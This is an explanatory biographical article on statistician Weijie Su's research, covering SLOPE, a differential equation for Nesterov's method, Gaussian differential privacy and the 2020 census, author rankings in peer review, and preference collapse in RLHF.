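# Weijie Su: from a Stanford statistics PhD to Wharton, language model alignment and OpenAI

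## Peking University and Stanford, 2007–2016: variable selection and accelerated optimization

Weijie Su is a statistician at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, who studies the mathematics behind machine learning. He studied at Peking University from 2007 to 2011, received a doctorate in statistics from Stanford in 2016 and joined Wharton the same year. There he first worked on optimization, data privacy and peer review. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he turned his group towards large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, which companies use to build chatbots and agents. In 2026 he won the COPSS Presidents' Award, which five North American statistical societies give each year to a younger statistician, and joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while on leave from Wharton. The award citation, in COPSS's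 *Presidents' Award*, includes convex optimization and high-dimensional inference, both of which he worked on as a doctoral student.

### From pure to applied mathematics

Su's year group at Peking University included Hong Wang and Yu Deng, who both won Fields Medals in 2026. Su had the best marks of his year in his major, according to 甲子光年's interview *甲小姐对话苏炜杰* (2026). His degree was in pure mathematics, and most of his classmates who stayed in research stayed in that field. In another interview, 网易's *苏炜杰获颁统计学最高奖，他也是北大数学07级校友* (2026), he attributed his move away from it largely to temperament. He cared about what was going on in society, and he saw mathematics that people could use in data science and compressed sensing (the recovery of a signal from surprisingly few measurements), which the press was then writing about a lot. He also entered many modelling contests, in which students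 have two or three days to solve a practical problem with statistics, optimization and programming.

From his second year to his fourth, Su took a second degree in economics. *追光者炜* (沈, 金 and 顾, 2026), a profile for a Ningbo news site, reports that economics taught him that many questions allow only an approximate answer, whereas pure mathematics had encouraged him to see the world as complete and exactly describable, and to put any gap down to immature tools. Su concedes that some of this is hindsight and that he did not think hard about his reasons at the time.

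Su interned at Microsoft Research Asia in the summer of 2010. In *苏炜杰加入OpenAI*, 胡 (2026) quotes him as crediting that internship and Stanford for his early contact with machine learning and his taste in applied research.

Su arrived at Stanford in September 2011, where his adviser was Emmanuel Candès, one of the founders of compressed sensing. Su says he learned from Candès that practical importance is the foundation of applied mathematics. He still begins, he says, by looking for the point where a problem touches society, and only then studies the underlying mathematics. Candès had picked up a similar outlook as a Stanford student himself. In Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candès wins Shaw Prize in math*, he recalls a culture of looking outward to see what people in other fields were struggling with. Su says he also learned from Candès to take time over his first paper and make it very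 good, because it would be the yardstick for every later one. Su published nothing until his third year, while the students around him published paper after paper.

### SLOPE: choosing variables without too many false finds

The first problem of this kind came from genetics. A researcher has measured thousands of genetic variants in a group of people and wants to know which of them affect cholesterol. The aim is to list variants worth following up in the laboratory, not to predict the next patient's cholesterol, since a blood test does that more cheaply. Each wrong entry on the list wastes time and money.

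Statisticians write this as y = Xβ + z, where y holds the n measured outcomes, X has one column for each of p variables, and z is random noise. The vector β holds the variables' coefficients, most of which are zero. Selecting a variable means claiming that its coefficient is not zero. If a procedure selects R variables and V of them are irrelevant, its false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when it selects nothing. An FDR of 10% means that, on average over repeated studies, a tenth of the reported findings are false.

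The standard tool was the Lasso, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. It applies the same λ to every variable. A high λ keeps out irrelevant variables but misses many relevant ones, while a low λ, which the usual tuning for prediction tends to pick, lets in many irrelevant ones. Benjamini and Hochberg had addressed this tradeoff for testing many hypotheses in 1995, with a procedure that sorts the test statistics by size, compares the largest with the strictest threshold, and relaxes the threshold at each step down the list.

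Bogdan, van den Berg and colleagues (2014), in *SLOPE*, built that idea into the penalty. Su and Candès were among the authors, an early version had come out as *Statistical estimation and testing via the sorted L1 norm* (2013), and the journal article followed in 2015. SLOPE stands for Sorted L-One Penalized Estimation, and its estimate is the vector b that minimizes

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ₁|b|₍₁₎ + λ₂|b|₍₂₎ + … + λₚ|b|₍ₚ₎

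where |b|₍₁₎ is the largest coefficient in absolute value, |b|₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. The weights fall with rank:

λᵢ = σΦ⁻¹(1 − iq/2p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q is the FDR the user will tolerate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. The problem stays convex, so a computer can solve it with roughly as much computation as the Lasso.

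Su and his coauthors proved that with these weights the FDR is at most q·p₀/p, where p₀ is the number of irrelevant variables. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and an orthogonal design, meaning that the columns of X are perpendicular and have length one. With such a design, the data reduce to one number per variable, which is its true coefficient plus noise.

In an example with four orthogonal variables, σ = 1 and q = 0.1, the four numbers are 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.3. SLOPE subtracts from each number the weight for its rank and sets any negative result to zero.

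| Rank | Observation | Weight | SLOPE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0 |

SLOPE selects the first two variables. A Lasso with the cautious threshold of 2.24 for every variable would do the same. If the 2.5 were 2.1 instead, the Lasso would drop that variable, while SLOPE would keep it with an estimate of 0.14. If the 3.0 were then replaced by another 1.0, the 2.1 would become the largest observation, so SLOPE would apply the weight of 2.24 to it and drop it too. A moderate signal is easier to select when there is also a strong one, which is how SLOPE adapts to the number of real effects without knowing it in advance.

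Subtraction alone can reverse the order of the observations. For example, it would turn 2.5 and 2.4 into 0.26 and 0.44, so SLOPE gives both the average, 0.35. Bradley Efron, also at Stanford, pointed out to the authors that this averaging is a version of a known algorithm for isotonic regression, which fits values that must keep a given order. Su later returned to isotonic regression in his work on peer review.

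The shrunken values are poor estimates of the effects. Bogdan and colleagues advise using SLOPE only to choose the variables, then refitting the model with those variables by ordinary least squares. In the first example, this restores the estimates to 3.0 and 2.5.

The guarantee no longer holds when columns are correlated. If SLOPE shrinks a real coefficient by 2, the missing part of the effect stays in the unexplained part of y, and irrelevant columns correlated with the real one can then seem to have effects of their own. Even weak correlation can be enough. Su and his coauthors drew all the entries of X independently at random, with 5,000 observations and either 2,500 or 10,000 variables, and the FDR still rose above its target as the number of real effects grew towards 100. To allow for the extra noise, they raise the later weights. For random designs like these with σ = 1, they multiply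 the second weight by √(1 + λ₁²/(n − 2)) and adjust the later ones in the same way.

Only a heuristic argument and simulations support this correction, not a theorem, but the simulations are encouraging. With 5,000 observations, 5,000 variables and signals barely above the noise, the corrected SLOPE kept the FDR at 10% and found between 45% and 70% of the real effects, while the cautious Lasso found fewer than 45%. A Lasso tuned for prediction found more than SLOPE, but its FDR was about 80%. The authors also ran a mock genetic study with independent variants, an assumption they acknowledge real genomes do not meet.

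SLOPE did better than Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, which inspired it, in one correlated problem. The simulation involved 1,000 experiments repeated in five laboratories, where each laboratory's bias shifted all of its results together. With 50 real effects and q = 0.1, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure came close to the right FDR on average, but the average was a poor guide to any single run. About 65% of runs contained no false discoveries (26% of all runs contained no discoveries at all), and in the others the false share could be almost anything. SLOPE, applied after a transformation that made the columns nearly perpendicular, gave a steadier false share and more true discoveries.

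Su and Candès then studied estimation error in *SLOPE is Adaptive to Unknown Sparsity and Asymptotically Minimax* (2015). A method is "minimax" if its worst-case error matches the best that any method could achieve. SLOPE meets that standard as the problem grows, without requiring the number of nonzero coefficients as an input.

### A differential equation for Nesterov's method

The SLOPE software used FISTA, an algorithm based on Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method, which was the subject of Su's other main project at Stanford. Nesterov's method minimizes a smooth convex function f, one shaped like a bowl. Plain gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, has a guaranteed error of order 1/k after k steps. Nesterov's method improves this to 1/k², the best possible rate for a method that uses only gradients. Cutting the guaranteed error a hundredfold therefore takes ten times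 as many steps with Nesterov's method, compared with a hundred times as many with gradient descent.

Each round has two lines:

xₖ = yₖ₋₁ − s∇f(yₖ₋₁)

yₖ = xₖ + ((k − 1)/(k + 2))(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

The first is an ordinary downhill step of size s. The second adds momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the last move. Nesterov's proof establishes the rate but gives little intuition for why that particular fraction works.

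Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, let the step size shrink to zero and looked at the curve that the iterates trace. (They had presented the work at a conference in 2014, and the journal version is from 2016.) The right clock is t = k√s. Combine the two lines, divide by √s, and write the differences between successive iterates in terms of the velocity X′ and the acceleration X″ of a smooth curve X(t). The momentum fraction is about 1 − 3/k, which is 1 − 3√s/t. The velocity then appears on both sides and cancels, and the terms of order √s leave

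X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

with X(0) = x₀ and X′(0) = 0. This is the motion of a particle in a bowl with friction 3/t. Early on the friction is heavy and the particle creeps. Later the friction fades and the particle overshoots the bottom and swings back, which accounts for the bumps that users of the method see in their error curves. The picture also suggested a practical change, to restart the clock from time to time so that the friction returns. Su and colleagues proved that a restarted scheme converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of work, when f is strongly convex (curved by at least some fixed amount everywhere).

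The proof of the 1/t² rate takes a few lines. Let x⋆ be a minimizer and define the energy

E(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + 2‖X + (t/2)X′ − x⋆‖²

Differentiate it, and use the equation to replace (3/2)X′ + (t/2)X″ by −(t/2)∇f(X). What remains is

E′ = 2t(f(X) − min f) − 2t⟨X − x⋆, ∇f(X)⟩

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the second term is at least as large as the first, and E never increases. E starts at 2‖x₀ − x⋆‖², so f(X(t)) − min f is at most 2‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/t². Substituting t = k√s gives almost exactly Nesterov's bound for the algorithm.

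The 3 is the difference between k + 2 and k − 1 in the momentum fraction, and it is the smallest constant that guarantees the 1/t² rate. If 3 is replaced by a general r and the energy is adjusted to match, the energy's derivative is at most −2t(f(X) − min f)(r − 3)/(r − 1). This bound is negative for r above 3, zero at 3 and positive just below. Su and colleagues showed that the rate itself can fail below 3, since with r = 1 and f(x) = x²/2 the error multiplied by t² keeps growing. Values above 3 keep the rate but worsen the constant in front. For values below 3, Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2017) showed in *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method* that the algorithm still converges at a rate of 1/kᵖ for every p below 2r/3.

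### What later researchers made of the equation

For strongly convex functions, Nesterov's method differs from Polyak's older heavy-ball method by one small term. That term disappears in the limit, so the two methods have the same limiting equation, even though the heavy-ball method can fail to converge at some step sizes. *Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2018), which Su co-wrote after moving to Wharton, kept the terms of order √s that the first derivation had dropped. Nesterov's equation then gains a term that the heavy-ball equation lacks, √s∇²f(X)X′, which adds friction in directions where the function curves steeply. The paper also used the more detailed equation to prove that the smallest squared gradient among the first k iterates of Nesterov's 1983 algorithm falls as 1/k³, where the earlier argument gave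 only 1/k².

A simpler question, whether the iterates xₖ themselves converge, stayed open for four decades. Nesterov's theorem covers only the values f(xₖ). If f has many minimizers, the values could approach the minimum while the iterates kept drifting near the set of minimizers without settling. For r > 3, several groups had ruled this out by showing that the integral of t(f(X) − min f) over all time is finite. This follows from an extra negative term in the derivative of the energy, but that term vanishes at r = 3, Nesterov's own case, so the argument does not work there.

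Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that the iterates do settle on one point. They began with Su's equation and Su's energy. Suppose the curve returns again and again to the neighbourhood of two different minimizers, z₁ and z₂. Write down the energy once with each in the place of x⋆. Both energies fall and stay above zero, so both have limits, and so does their difference H. In the difference the terms with f and with the squared velocity cancel, leaving

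t·D′ + 2D = H

where D is the squared distance to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂. This simple linear equation forces D to converge. But D approaches −‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever the curve comes close to z₁, and +‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever it comes close to z₂. Both can hold only if z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

Jang and Ryu arrived at the decisive subtraction through long sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, an LLM, in October 2025. About 80% of the arguments it produced were wrong. They discarded those and prompted the model to develop the ideas that looked promising, and it eventually produced the final argument. Ryu and other specialists had tried the problem before without finding it. Going from the equation to the algorithm was then routine work, which they estimate at a day or two by hand. GPT-5 and the successors available at the time failed when asked about the algorithm directly, and Jang and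 Ryu credit much of the success to the continuous-time simplification.

They later found that one well-made prompt could get a proof from the same model, on the third try. However, the proof in the log they print relies on the integral of t‖X′‖² being finite, and they write in the introduction that existing techniques cannot show this at r = 3 and that it may be false. The proof in the body of the paper does not use the integral. In an early version of the paper, they also claimed partial results for r between 1 and 3, based on an AI-generated argument that they had checked less carefully. They withdrew these results after finding an error that invalidated the whole argument, which left that range open.

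Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen started from Jang and Ryu's first announcement and independently reached the result for the algorithm within days, in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (2025). Their version also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and FISTA, the algorithm in the SLOPE software. *A unified continuous-discrete framework for Nesterov acceleration*, from August 2026, continues this line of work and cites both Su's equation and Jang and Ryu's proof. When asked that month for his most representative work, Su named the differential equation first.

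The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Weijie Su* gives his dissertation title as "Multiple Testing and Minimax Estimation in Sparse Linear Regression", which suggests that the dissertation came from the other half of his doctoral research. He received his PhD in 2016, along with the Theodore W. Anderson Dissertation Award, the Stanford statistics department's annual prize for a thesis in theory.

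## Wharton from 2016: differential privacy, the census and peer review

Su joined Wharton's statistics department as an assistant professor in 2016. By September 2022 he was an associate professor and co-director of the Penn Research in Machine Learning center, according to the International Chinese Statistical Association's *MDSS22 Prize Spotlight*. He became a full professor in 2026. He also holds secondary appointments in Penn's departments of computer science and biostatistics.

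In 2019 he received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching, and in 2020 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship for early-career scientists. In 2022 he won the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' Peter Hall Prize for early-career research and became the first winner of an early career prize in data science from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM). COPSS also lists among his awards the American Statistical Association's Noether Early Career Award for nonparametric statistics (methods that do not assume a particular shape for the data's distribution).

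### Privacy as a hypothesis test

Deleting names from a dataset often fails to hide the people in it. The *New York Times* identified people in search logs that AOL had released as anonymous, and two researchers did the same with film ratings from Netflix. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the results an organization publishes. A hospital might publish its patients' average cholesterol plus a random number large enough to hide any one patient's effect on the average but small enough to keep the average useful.

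The original definition has two parameters, ε and δ. Let M be the noisy procedure, and let S and S′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. For every set E of possible results, the definition requires

P(M(S) is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) is in E) + δ

When ε and δ are small, every result is almost as likely whichever of the two records the dataset contains.

But organizations rarely publish just one result, and each release leaks a little more. If two procedures have parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂), together they satisfy the definition with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). This sum overstates the leak, and in general no single pair of numbers describes it exactly. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) therefore replaced the pair with a curve.

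They started with an attacker who sees the published result and must decide whether Alice is in the data. The attacker can raise a false alarm when she is absent or miss her when she is present. For each false alarm rate α, the curve gives the lowest miss rate any attacker could achieve. Other statisticians had described privacy as a test of this kind since 2010, but Dong and colleagues defined it by the whole curve.

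Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) is the special case with one parameter, μ. It guarantees that finding Alice is at least as hard as looking at a single random number and telling whether it came from a bell curve centered at 0 or one centered at μ, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker's miss rate is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose that μ = 1 and the attacker accepts 5% false alarms. The best strategy is to raise the alarm when the number exceeds 1.645. If Alice is present, the number falls below that with probability Φ(0.645), or about 74%, so the attacker detects her 26% of the time. Blind guessing with the same false alarm rate would detect her 5% of the time. At μ = 3 the attacker would succeed 91% of the time.

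Several releases combine by a simple rule:

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²)

Four releases at μ = 0.5 therefore together give μ = 1. In a count of patients, for example, one person changes the total by at most 1, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives μ = 0.5. An attacker can average four independently noised copies of the count, halving the standard deviation to 1, which gives μ = 1.

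Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for privacy. Just as sums of many small random quantities tend towards a bell curve, the combined curve of many releases that each leak a little information tends towards a GDP curve, even if none of them used Gaussian noise. In one of their examples, the approximation was already very close after ten releases.

Training a neural network on private data can involve thousands of such releases. At each step, the private version of the usual algorithm draws a random batch of examples, limits the influence of each one, and adds Gaussian noise before updating the model. Zhiqi Bu, Dong, Su and Qi Long, a biostatistician at Penn, studied this procedure in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). They found that its total privacy loss is approximately

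μ = p√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where p is the share of the data in each batch, T is the number of steps, and σ is the size of the noise relative to the largest influence that one example may have. With 60,000 images, batches of 256, fifteen passes through the data and σ = 1.3, μ comes to about 0.23. An attacker with a 5% false alarm rate would then detect a given image about 8% of the time. This analysis gives a stronger guarantee than the earlier standard method for the same training run, so a developer can add less noise and get a more accurate model within the same privacy limit. Long later worked with Su on language models too.

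### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau did not use Su's privacy advances to protect the 2020 census data, although COPSS's description of them as "applied to the 2020 US Decennial Census" could suggest that it did. In 2017, two years before the GDP paper appeared, the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the census, according to *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018). Its system, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), tracks privacy loss with a different variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy. According to *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021), GDP is slightly stronger, because every procedure that satisfies it also satisfies the zero-concentrated version, but not vice versa.

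Su's contribution was to analyze the Bureau's system afterwards. The Bureau had itself asked whether the census was more private than its published guarantees. Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think*, showed that it was. (The first Su is Buxin Su, also at Penn; the journal *PNAS* published the study in 2025.)

The system works at eight geographical levels, from the whole country down to the block, and answers ten sets of questions at each. It adds whole-number noise with a distribution close to a bell curve. The Bureau had approximated this noise with its continuous counterpart when adding up the privacy loss, which made its bound on the loss looser than necessary. Su and his coauthors worked with the whole-number noise directly, calculating the main part of the trade-off curve by formula and bounding the rest numerically.

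With δ fixed at 10⁻¹¹, they lowered the proven ε from 11.07 to 10.13 for states and from 1.06 to 0.92 for blocks, without any change to the published data. Alternatively, the Bureau could have kept its stated ε at each level and added less noise:

| Level | Noise variance used | Variance that would have been enough | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 68.49 | 54.19 | 20.9% |
| State | 5.00 | 4.25 | 15.1% |
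| County | 16.12 | 13.28 | 17.6% |
| Block | 456.62 | 343.27 | 24.8% |

The Bureau could have used this slack to add less noise and still keep the privacy it promised, but the census would then have been less private than the one it released. The abstract of the January 2025 revision describes the protection after the noise reduction as "nearly the same" at each level. The possible reduction is smaller, 8.59% at every level, if the Bureau fixes only the total budget for all eight levels. Part of the difference arises because the calculation is less precise when the noise differs between levels.

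The authors tested the effect on 2010 census data for Pennsylvania. Reducing the noise cut the mean squared error by 14% for the state and almost 25% for blocks, after a simple correction that removed negative counts. They also added noise to survey data and estimated how earnings vary with education. With their noise levels, the error in the state-level estimate was 61% lower, but that figure is an average of only three random runs.

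### The Isotonic Mechanism

Peer review is another problem of recovering a signal from noise. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,673 in 2014 to 9,454 in 2020, and the number of experienced reviewers did not keep up. When NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice in 2021, the results implied that a second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

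Authors know their own papers well but have every reason to exaggerate if a conference asks them for scores. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), which he wrote alone, Su proposed asking them only to rank their submissions from best to worst. The Isotonic Mechanism then looks for the scores closest to the reviewers' that also respect the author's order. If y₁, …, yₙ are the reviewers' scores, listed in that order, it minimizes

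(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

over all new scores with r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ. Suppose reviewers give three papers 7, 4 and 6, and the author ranks them in that order. The second and third scores contradict the ranking, so the mechanism averages them and returns 7, 5 and 5. This is isotonic regression, the averaging that Efron had recognized inside SLOPE. It keeps the total at 17, so an author cannot use a ranking to raise every score.

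Su proved that honest ranking maximizes the author's expected benefit under three assumptions. The author must know the true order of the papers. The reviewers' errors must be statistically interchangeable between papers. The author's total benefit must be the sum of the benefits from each paper, with each extra point in a paper's score worth at least as much as the one before. Su defends this last assumption by noting that higher scores can bring a talk or an award as well as acceptance.

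This is because a false ranking tends to pull scores together, while such an author prefers them spread out. Suppose two papers deserve 8 and 4, and the reviewers score them correctly. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, whereas a reversed one changes both to 6. If the author's benefit from each paper is the number of points above 5, the total benefit is 3 with the honest ranking and 2 with the reversed one. But if the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6 and the author cares only about acceptance, lying gets both papers accepted instead of one. Su acknowledged that the theorem does not cover such authors.

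An honest ranking also makes the scores more accurate, especially when reviews are noisy and the author has many papers. If the range of true quality stays fixed, the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of papers n for the raw scores, but only as the cube root of n for the adjusted scores.

Coauthorship complicates the method because an author could rank a good joint paper last to favor papers written without that coauthor. Wu, Xu and colleagues, including Su, extended it to such cases in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (2023). They divide the submissions into groups whose papers share a set of authors and adjust each group separately.

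### Testing the rankings at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let Su's team try the idea in 2023, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. Right after the deadline, the team sent a survey to every author listed on the 6,538 submissions and told them that their answers would not affect any decision. About 30% of authors completed it, and 1,342 of them ranked several papers each, covering 2,592 submissions.

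Nobody knows a paper's true score, so the team picked one review at random and used the average of the paper's other reviews as the target. Adjusting the single score with the authors' rankings reduced its mean squared error against that target by 21.3% in a version that gives priority to the authors with the longest rankings, and by 19.4% in the grouped version. The target is itself noisy, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. But conferences normally average three or four reviews, which leaves less noise to remove than in a single review.

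The rankings contained real but limited information. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.50 for those they ranked lowest, and for 42% of authors the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one. When two coauthors ranked the same pair of papers, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

Su, his Wharton colleague Bingxin Zhao and others later counted citations to the ranked papers. Papers that authors had ranked first had about twice as many citations as those ranked last. The rankings also predicted citations better than review scores did, which gave Bouloutian's *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review* (2026) its title. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and authors may do more to promote the papers they like best. In *Authors can identify influential AI research by ranking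 their own work* (2026), Su told The Daily Pennsylvanian that rankings could help conferences direct scarce reviewing time to papers that need a closer look.

### Objections, and the first use in real decisions

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the ICML study with comments from other researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. One concern was that longer rankings improve scores more, which could unfairly favor senior researchers with large groups. Only 24% of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply that 77% of papers had at least one such author. They also tried splitting long rankings by topic, which made the gains more even. For the two authors who ranked 17 papers, the squared error rose from 1.00 to 1.35, still below the 2.16 of the raw scores. For authors with two papers,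 it fell slightly, from 2.17 to 2.10. The overall reduction in error remained about 21%.

Gaming is harder to rule out. Several commenters pointed out that a professor might favor the paper of a student who is about to look for a job, or rank a safe paper below a borderline one to get both accepted. ICML takes place every year, so authors could also learn what works. The 2023 data cannot settle this, because those rankings had no consequences. In the survey, 59% of authors thought they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Su and colleagues accept that the mechanism may fail in practice if authors want something other than what the theorem assumes.

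Their main answer is to start with uses where authors gain little by lying. Under one proposal, each participating paper would start with three reviews. The conference would add two more for the 30% of papers where the reviewers' scores and the adjusted scores differ most, and one more for the next 40%, for an average of four per paper. The area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, would see the size of the difference but not its direction, so they would not know whether the author rated the paper highly.

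ICML 2026, held in Seoul in July, was the first conference to use the rankings in its decisions. It received 26,600 valid submissions. Su was its Scientific Integrity Chair, and Buxin Su was an associate chair. In May the team described a randomized experiment, already under way there, that brought the adjusted scores into decision-making. They planned to use the scores mainly to direct area chairs' attention, not to accept or reject papers automatically, and expected to report the results later in the year. In *Wharton Professor Weijie Su Receives 2026 COPSS Presidents' Award*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative already says the mechanism has "significantly improved" peer review in AI research. However, the evidence in the 2023 study and the rejoinder comes from rankings that had no effect on decisions.

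ICML 2026 also placed hidden prompts in submissions to deter reviewers from using AI where the rules forbade it. Su will be a program chair of ICML 2027, according to NetEase.

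## The turn to language models after ChatGPT: preference alignment and watermarks

In an interview with 甲子光年, Su says his view of AI changed with the appearance of AlphaGo, a program that beat top Go players, in 2016 and ChatGPT in late 2022. They convinced him that AI was more than just another new technology and would change how society works. He recalls that he and his students struggled with the decision before changing direction. They planned to use their knowledge of statistics and applied mathematics to work on the problems that AI was raising. Most of the other work for which he won the COPSS award predates this change, but he says it made the move to LLMs fairly natural.

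Two of the group's main topics since then have been how LLMs learn from human preferences and how to detect LLM-generated text. Qi Long, Su's coauthor on private deep learning, worked with him on both.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into scores

Developers made LLMs into useful chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They take a model that has already learned from text and example answers, have it write two answers to the same question, and ask a person which is better. People can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which

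P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, coffee's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Finally, the developers train the LLM to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the LLM could drift into strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

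### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this procedure distorts people's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Jiancong Xiao, who led the work, was a postdoctoral researcher under Su and Long. The paper came out in May 2024 and was revised in August 2025. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published it in a special issue on AI.

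Let π be the probability that the trained LLM gives an answer, and π_ref the probability that the starting model gives it. Standard RLHF maximizes the average of

r − β log(π/π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). People's preferences, however, are proportional to exp(r). The two agree for every question only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all answers the same probability, which no real LLM does.

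Suppose that 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea. The trained LLM's suggestions then depend heavily on β and on the starting model:

| Starting model (coffee/tea) | β | Coffee after RLHF | Tea after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 80/20 | 1 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 20/80 | 1 | 27.3% | 72.7% |

With β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this near disappearance of the minority answer. With β = 1, the formula multiplies people's odds by the starting model's odds. A low β favors the majority opinion, as Penn DBEI, the university's biostatistics department, says the bias often does. But the last row of the table shows that a starting model with the opposite leaning can make the minority's choice the LLM's usual answer.

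The case against a low β is weaker if the reward model is imperfect. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that β may then help by correcting scores that are too close together or too far apart.

### Matching the split

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues looked for a different term R(π) to add to the reward. For one question, with answers numbered i, the training would maximize the sum of πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum there is a constant λ for which

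rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) + λ = 0

If the LLM is to match people's preferences, rᵢ must equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substitute this and differentiate with respect to π, and the result is a differential equation for the unknown term:

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Its solutions are −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants only add a fixed amount to the total, so −log π is in effect the only choice. The average of −log π is the entropy of the LLM's answers, a standard measure of how varied they are.

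In the coffee example, let the scores be log 0.6 and log 0.4. Always suggesting coffee earns an average reward of −0.51, while a 60/40 mix earns −0.67, so reward alone favors coffee every time. The new term adds 0.67 to the mix and nothing to the constant answer, so the mix now scores higher, at 0 compared with −0.51. Preference matching keeps the −log π term found in standard RLHF with β = 1 but drops log π_ref, a bonus for responses the starting model was likely to produce.

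Dropping the old penalty caused trouble in practice. The starting model's habits also keep an LLM writing normal sentences, and almost all possible strings of words are nonsense that a reward model has never learned to score. One answer from a model trained with pure preference matching just repeated the word "thank". On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is, where lower usually means more fluent) rose from about 7 to 2,344. The authors therefore used −log π only for answers that the starting model gives a probability of at least α, and kept the old penalty for the rest. The guarantee covers only answers that meet this threshold, and the authors admit that this way of recognizing natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

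They tested the revised method on OPT-1.3B and on Llama-2-7B, a larger Meta model, using a public collection of 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. For each test question they generated two answers and compared the LLM's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's. Their metric, preference matching divergence, is zero when the two agree. The May 2024 version reports these as its main results:

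| Model | Training | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Preference matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | Preference matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

Divergence fell by about 30% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. It also fell in every other setting they tried, but for some values of β the best α reduced it by only 13% to 26%.

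The remaining gap is large. An LLM that always gave one answer, to which the reward model assigned a probability of 11%, would have a divergence of 2.23. If that probability were 21%, the divergence would be 1.57. The answers also became much longer, and their measured entropy fell, although the new term is meant to increase variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the LLM on fewer answers.

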